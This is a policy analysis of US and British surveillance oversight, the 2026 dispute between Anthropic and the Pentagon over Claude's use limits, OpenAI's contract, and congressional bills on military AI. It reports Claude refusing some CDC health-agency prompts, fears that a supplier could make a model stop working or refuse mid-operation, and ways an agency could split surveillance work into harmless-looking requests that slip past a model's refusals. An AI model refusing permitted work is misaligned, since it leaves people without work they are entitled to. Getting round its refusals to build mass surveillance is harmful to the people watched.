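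As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal of Section 702 in the annual defence bill. Supporters want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if they wait (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Privacy groups want Congress to debate the law separately and require a warrant for searches about Americans.

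If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. The court would then have to review about 577 times as many targets as it approved individually in 2025. It could not handle that number, and many of the targets would fail the probable-cause test because they are not agents of a foreign power.

The executive branch may try to avoid this. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might not need the court's approval, which would leave Americans with less protection than they had before the law lapsed.

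### Data that agencies buy

The court's rules apply only to data that agencies obtain under the surveillance act. Agencies can also buy information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell records about people's movements, purchases and internet use. Much of this information comes from phone apps and online advertising.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's historical location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when an agency buys similar records on the open market. Privacy groups call this the data broker loophole and want Congress to close it.

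In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, including data from Americans' phones. It kept the American data separately, and staff needed special permission to search it, which they had received five times in two and a half years. The NSA confirmed in a letter released in January 2024 that it bought some internet records about Americans without a warrant. The records showed connections between computers but not the contents of messages.

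The Defense Intelligence Agency's five searches suggest that an internal rule can restrain an agency. But no judge had approved the rule, and the agency could change it. In 2022 a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned that commercial data could be used to identify everyone who had attended a protest. The panel also found that the intelligence agencies did not fully know what data they were buying.

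For a long time, the cost of analysis limited what agencies could do with so much material. To use invented figures, suppose an agency holds 10 million messages and a person takes two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 167 years of full-time work. A language model that cost a hundredth of a cent per message could do it for $1,000. Agencies that once had to choose whom to investigate could then search everyone for a pattern. A model can also connect a location record to a purchase and a social media account, each of which reveals little on its own. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought to rule out the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance.

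AI could also make the existing search rules harder to apply. The surveillance act defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. That covers typing in the professor's email address. It is less clear whether it covers asking a model to summarise a target's correspondence and receiving a paragraph about the professor, whom the agent never named. The FBI's filter caused months of uncertainty over a much simpler function. If agencies decide that such requests aren't queries, the official query count could stay low while they learn more about Americans.

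### Two approvals in Britain

Britain requires both a minister and a judge to approve the most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant without this approval, but a commissioner must review it within three working days.

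The minister answers to Parliament and wants the agencies to succeed, while the commissioner has no stake in the operation. The two reviewers are therefore less likely to share blind spots than two immigration agents looking at one phone. Both still depend on the agency's account of the facts, and nobody normally argues for the person under surveillance.

For bulk interception, the system somewhat resembles Section 702, because the commissioner approves a broad warrant and its purposes, not each foreign target. But if an analyst wants to select the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands and read their contents, the agency needs a further warrant with both approvals. American privacy groups want a similar rule, except that this protection depends on the person's location, not their nationality.

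The law also covers large databases, including purchased ones, about people who are mostly of no interest to the intelligence agencies. The agencies normally need a warrant with both approvals to keep and examine such a database. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, so a database's classification now determines which procedure the agencies must follow.

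Britain's commissioners also refuse few applications, typically well under 1% of several thousand, according to their annual reports. As with the American court, these figures can't show how strict the review is.

The commissioners are better protected from removal than the American board members were. The prime minister generally cannot remove one without a vote in both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. But their terms last only three years, and the prime minister makes the appointments on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor, so a commissioner who wants another term still needs the approval of people in government.

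## The Anthropic dispute: a supplier setting limits on military use

Surveillance judges and judicial commissioners hold public office, but in 2026 a private company, Anthropic, tried to restrain the American military through the terms of a contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain, and two federal courts have reached different conclusions about whether the exclusion was lawful.

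### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses",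 the kind of wording Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made standard in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, reportedly with Claude's help. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use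 in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

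Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Claude was still in use when the war with Iran began the next day.

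Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (2018 supply-chain act) |
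| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Which court reviewed it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |

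Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Jones Walker explains that this order belonged to a separate case and that Lin's injunction stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the order undid it.

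In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose these penalties.

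The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. They reasoned that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. They also reasoned that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions of Claude. The majority found no retaliation, because the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

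Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" requires deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Both courts have a point on the technical facts. Anthropic could not switch Claude off in the middle of a mission, but it could train the next version to refuse something the current one does. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so they might find such refusals, but only for the kinds of request they test.

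Ending the government's own contract would have left Claude inside contractors' products such as Palantir's Maven, so the government also had a reason to go further. That reason does not justify Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin found that ban unlawful, along with Trump's order to the whole government. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

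Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", every major AI developer could meet the definition, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. The law also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. As of 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in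 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company shares both of Anthropic's limits and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

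| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even where it is lawful | The system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
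| Department intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Covered by the same two limits | Need a separate agreement |
| Means of checking | A contractual promise; Anthropic cannot see the prompts | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is much weaker because its ban applies only where policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can satisfy without approving each target, so the ban rules out little that the department would otherwise allow.

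OpenAI says its contract preserves today's rules even if the government later changes them. The published text supports this claim most clearly on testing, where it cites the January 2023 directive by date. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models, which run in data centres rather than on weapons. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. The lack of an onboard model is an obstacle if an enemy jams a drone's radio link, but a drone with a working connection could still, in principle, receive its target from a model in a data centre.

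On surveillance, OpenAI's terms are in some ways stronger than Anthropic's. On 2 March the company added language against "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, which would cover one person as well as millions. It also names commercially acquired data, whose use Amodei had given as an example of lawful but dangerous surveillance. Because of the words "deliberate" and "intentionally", the terms may not cover information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. The department might also argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to illegal surveillance, but then the mention of purchased data would have little purpose.

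Anthropic and OpenAI each consider the other's protections inadequate. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Anthropic had earlier told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". OpenAI replies that other developers have reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI still opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

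### The case for supplier limits

Anthropic's argument about weapons concerns reliability. Amodei wrote that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the department to improve reliability. In a January email to Michael, he said the limits came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the department's conduct of operations.

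An AI supplier knows things about its model that a military customer doesn't, because it trained the model and has watched it fail in many settings. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load for a similar reason, and an air force would be unwise to treat that limit as political interference. But the military knows more about the battlefield, and it can test the model with secret data that the supplier never sees. The supplier's knowledge is a good reason to make it disclose the model's failures, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

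The argument about surveillance depends on the law instead, because a model might be very good at surveillance. Amodei wrote that AI can assemble the personal data agencies buy without a warrant into a picture of someone's life "automatically and at massive scale". If such surveillance is legal, he wrote, it is "only because the law has not yet caught up". Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until it does, one advantage of a contract over a Pentagon directive is that the department cannot rewrite it alone.

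Suppliers can also argue that they are free to choose what they sell. Amodei said it was the department's prerogative to pick a contractor closer to its own views, and he offered to help it move to another provider. On this argument, a supplier's limits are terms that the government can refuse, so they take no power away from elected leaders.

### The case against

Trump and Hegseth's main objection was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object strongly if another company refused to support the defence of an ally.

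Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Banning two categories of use in advance is different from approving missions one by one. But Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is right, Anthropic would have decided some urgent cases itself, which in practice would have given it a role in operations. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond its usage policies.

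Critics also fear that a supplier could fail the armed forces in a crisis. Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). Katsas made a similar point at the May hearing, saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

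A small precedent dates from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem. The military used a different version with fewer restrictions, so the case is weak evidence of how often Claude would refuse a soldier. But a ship's crew under attack, unlike a health agency in most cases, cannot wait for a fix.

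Companies also have commercial motives. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations", and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. But Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of its refusal, which suggests that it meant what it said about the two limits. A supplier that is short of money might still give way, and a company might give up limits that it values less. Anthropic itself agreed to remove most of its other restrictions during the talks.

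The Pentagon said it didn't want to do the things Anthropic prohibited. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. He also denied wanting autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in the short term, and the dispute was mostly about who may set the rules. The two sides may also have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous". It is unclear from Parnell's statement whether he would count buying location records as surveillance.

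### What a supplier can see

An overseer needs information, and Anthropic had almost none about how the military used its models. It could not see the department's prompts or the risk score that the military version of Claude recorded for each one. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically.

Anthropic could still ask about military use, as its executive did after the Maduro operation, but Michael then cited that question as a reason to distrust the company. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts will therefore ask fewer questions, which makes its promise to enforce limits less credible.

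OpenAI should be able to see more. It says that running its own filters in the cloud will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits. This arrangement is better if it works as described, but no outside body has published a check of it. Cleared engineers also have to keep secrets, so they could not simply announce a violation if they found one. OpenAI could terminate the contract, but the public might never learn why.

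A developer can also train a model to refuse requests, without having to watch the customer. But the model receives a request without information about how the answer will be used. A request to rank the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether an analyst will study the ranking or a launcher will fire at the first vehicle on the list. In surveillance, an agency could split the work into many ordinary-looking requests, each linking one record to another.

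### When another company will sell

In June 2018, Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired the following year. Thousands of employees had signed a letter objecting that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen had resigned. The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

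Other suppliers, including Palantir, took over Google's work on Maven. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Five months later it received its own Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

For several years, Google's employees changed what their employer did, but they didn't change what the Pentagon could buy. The Pentagon let Google leave without punishing it. Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military and to control part of how it used the product, which helps explain why the Pentagon responded more harshly.

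At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's agreement three days later supports his point. A refusal has more effect when the product is hard to replace, and Hegseth's threat to compel delivery suggests that Claude was hard to replace, at least for a while. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

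Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms OpenAI obtained. Amodei publicly complained about purchased data, and within four days OpenAI added the ban on using it, though OpenAI says only that it wanted to make its principles clear. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If several companies insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid that limit by switching suppliers.

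The September ruling makes this less likely. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also complains of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company deciding whether to refuse must now consider that it could lose its business with other defence contractors as well as its own contract.

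### A ban on full autonomy when approval is nominal

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. If an officer approves each target, even after only a glance, a human is still in the loop, so Anthropic's limit would not apply. The company did not object to systems that nominate targets or to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, which Amodei called vital to the defence of democracy.

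This is a serious weakness, because the reliability argument applies to both kinds of system. The weak reviewer in the earlier worked example lowered the share of wrong targets only from 10% to 8.6%, so a model too unreliable to fire by itself is not much safer with a reviewer like that.

According to the Congressional Research Service, there was also no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, the use that the limit prohibited. Claude did help identify points of interest for targeting in Iran, which the contract allowed. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of the company's models.

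A more useful condition would also cover decision-support systems. A supplier could require the customer to test reviewers with planted errors, or to show them the date and source of the intelligence behind each recommendation. The supplier of the whole targeting platform, which in Maven is Palantir rather than Anthropic, could build the date and source into the screen.

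## Congress as overseer, and the lobbying it receives

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that legislators should decide how the armed forces may use AI, because an act of Congress would bind every supplier and the next president too. A limit in one supplier's contract stops applying when the Pentagon switches to another supplier.

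### The argument for legislation, and the objections

Rozenshtein, a law professor, accepts that companies may choose their customers and that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. He objects to a chief executive and a defense secretary settling the rules for the whole country by haggling. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a president in 2029 who wants to drop the AI company xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing. Many of those readers would want the government to be free to do so.

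Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, agrees that the limits belong in statute, but he is more willing to let suppliers build limits into their products as an additional safeguard. He works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

Some senators accepted the criticism. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said the dispute was happening "because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. Thom Tillis, a Republican, said Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could lead to mass surveillance. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, was less concerned, saying "there are other sources" if Anthropic refused.

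One objection to oversight by Congress is that Congress is slow. In December 2025 it told the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models, but gave it until June 2027 to do this and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. AI companies will release many new models in that time. This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into law, but a weaker one against requiring the Pentagon to record who approved each target, because that duty would make sense whichever model the Pentagon used.

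Secrecy is harder to overcome. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, but they depend on the Pentagon to tell them what exists. The senators who asked for the findings on the Minab school strike knew exactly what they wanted but didn't get it by their one-week deadline.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for their "Government and Regulation", although the president's supporters can also point out that it makes him commander in chief. A law about which weapons the Pentagon may buy, and how it must test them, is much easier to defend than one telling a general how to fight a particular battle, which might well be unconstitutional.

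Some legislators want to write Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, into law. Congress did this with another internal military document in 2005, during a war, when it limited military interrogators to the techniques listed in an Army manual. President George W. Bush signed that law but said he would interpret it consistently with his own powers as commander in chief. A president might do the same with a law on AI.

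### What Congress can do to an unwilling Pentagon

Congress can forbid a use of AI or refuse to fund it. It can also withhold money until it receives information, as senators tried to do with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget to obtain the Minab report. The Senate can delay or reject nominees for senior posts.

Congressional committees can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and records. In February 2026, an AI safety group, a government watchdog and a libertarian student organisation jointly asked them to investigate the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The groups wanted Hegseth to testify, documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and regular reports on AI in classified systems, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*. A House Armed Services Committee staffer said the committee was tracking the dispute but had not weighed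 in.

The majority party generally controls subpoenas, so a Congress led by the president's party seldom uses them against him. Even when the opposition is in charge, enforcing a subpoena is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021, after President Trump had left office.

### What Congress required in 2025

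Congress passes most rules on military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. It is one of the few bills Congress regards as essential, and by December 2025 it had become law for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025).

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, examine the most important ones. Under section 1061, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and explain why and for how long. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. However, section 1061 doesn't require a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon predicted.

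Section 1533 created the team that will assess AI models. Assessments are required only for systems with at least 500 users a year, and they exclude systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. A targeting tool used by 50 analysts could therefore go unassessed, even if they used it to nominate thousands of targets.

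In Section 1535, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up, by 1 April 2026, a committee on advanced AI led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision-making", but Congress gave it no staff or budget. By the end of June, the Pentagon had published nothing to show that the committee existed. The Pentagon didn't have to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the committee doesn't exist, but it makes the committee's progress hard to check.

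Another section requires each intelligence agency to track the effectiveness, safety and fairness of its AI, according to Lawfare. All four provisions give Congress information or make agencies write their own standards, and none requires a person to approve anything.

### The bills of 2026

Legislators went further after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The table shows the main proposals and their status on 8 December 2026.

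| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it requires of people | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guardrails Act, March | Slotkin (Democrat) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" when autonomous weapons use lethal force | Sent to committee; similar wording in the Senate defence bill |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, June | Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) | Bars offensive, fully autonomous weapons | Not passed; the Senate committee left out its ban on AI in nuclear targeting |
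| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam (Democrats) | "Ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Substantial parts entered the Senate defence bill |
| HALO Act, June | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A named commander must have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Sent to committee |
| Senate defence bill | Committee draft, based on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons (Democrats) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Committee approved it 18–9; not yet law |
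| House defence bill, section 1513 | House Armed Services Committee | The Pentagon must identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force | Committee approved its bill 44–12; the House passed it on 22 July; not yet law |

Most of this wording would not require a person to approve each target. Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office says of her bill that "humans are the ones authorizing when and how" autonomous weapons fire, but the text is weaker. It uses the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and adds supervision. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in a valley for two hours could probably satisfy the bill.

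Her bill does have one measurable standard. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would let the defense secretary waive the rule for up to a year at a time, but only by certifying that the weapon makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. The Pentagon would therefore have to measure how often its own people select the wrong target, which armed forces rarely know. Oddly, a weapon that doesn't need a waiver would not have to meet this standard.

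*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate committee's draft as the most detailed framework in either chamber's defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. An investigator examining a strike like Minab would find those records more useful than the phrase about judgment.

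The draft also has weaknesses. It gives new testing duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law but doesn't directly address waivers, as Basumallik and colleagues note. The committee that wrote these limits isn't neutral either, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

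The House bill demands less but covers more of the software that armed forces use. It applies to AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software for developing targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would include Maven, the targeting platform that Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out. But the House would let the Pentagon write the policy itself and take a year to do so.

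Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has a broad scope and would impose firmer duties. It would apply to weapon systems that use AI to recommend or rank targets, although the Pentagon could still argue that Maven is not a weapon system. Operators would see in near real time how good the underlying data were, and one commander would be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements".

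That commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, possibly a four-star general in charge of a whole region. Such an officer can't examine 1,000 targets in a day. But in Gaza, the decisions with the largest effects applied to whole classes of people, and it is still unclear who authorised each change in Lavender's threshold. A law that made one named officer responsible for such a decision would make it harder to blame the officer who approved a single target.

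#### Nuclear launch

Republicans and Democrats already agreed to some extent about nuclear weapons. In 2023, four members of Congress from both parties proposed banning AI from making launch decisions. The Senate draft would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That wording leaves a gap, because a president who orders a launch after software wrongly reports incoming missiles has still made the decision personally. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use Of Artificial* (2026), but the committee did not include that ban.

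#### Surveillance

Slotkin's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". This would apply wherever the data came from, so it would cover location records bought from data brokers. The Senate draft would also ban AI monitoring of individuals in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), but Liang finds its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

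These limits apply to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. They would not apply to the FBI or to the immigration agents who use Mobile Fortify. Congress would need to pass separate laws to cover them.

#### Where the defence bill stands

Slotkin had expected her text to enter the Senate draft before the committee met. She told NOTUS that this showed agreement between the parties, since nobody would have let "a controversial thing" in. A Republican, Tom Barrett of Michigan, also drafted an amendment, which would require human judgment in "offensive lethal force by autonomous weapon systems" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

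Despite agreement on AI, the bill ran into other disputes. *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House passed its version largely on party lines and that Senate Democrats held up theirs to protest the Iran war. On 8 December, both chambers released new versions that still differed (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Senate's rules on human judgment will become law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

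### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. The most immediate effect will be on what Congress can find out. Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings that Republican chairs did not want, and subpoena the Minab report, Maven's records for that target and the list of weapons that have received waivers. The Pentagon's report on advanced AI is due on 31 January, which gives them an early chance to question Pentagon leaders.

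The Senate will also have some influence over the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, because senators normally have to confirm the senior officer chosen to lead such a command. They could ask the nominee how the command will keep its weapons buyers separate from its weapons testers, and delay a vote until they get an answer.

New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them until January 2029. Limits on AI have the best chance as part of the defence bill, because a veto would reject the whole bill, including military pay raises. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with the required two-thirds of both houses. Limits on AI alone would probably not attract enough Republicans for an override.

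The Democrats now in control have more reason to investigate this administration than Republicans did, but they may lose interest if their own party wins the presidency. Duties that the Pentagon must perform every year, whoever is in charge, would last longer than a series of hearings.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that sell AI to the armed forces also lobby the people who write the rules. Palantir, which makes Maven, disclosed about $5.8 million in federal lobbying for 2024. Anduril, which makes drones and the software that runs them, disclosed less. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million in 2024.

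These totals show little about lobbying on military oversight. Companies have to report the subjects and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each. OpenAI's total could include lobbying on electricity, copyright and state AI laws. The totals also omit some lobbying, because an employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on it generally doesn't have to register.

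A larger lobbying total doesn't necessarily mean more pressure against oversight either. Anthropic increased its lobbying while defending limits on the military, and Palantir might welcome a rule that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports the AI industry, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Anduril. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Both figures predate most of the campaign.

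These groups fought mainly over civilian regulation, especially whether Congress should override state AI laws. A candidate who accepted help from either side might still feel some obligation when voting on military AI. But the spending is poor evidence about any particular vote on autonomous weapons.

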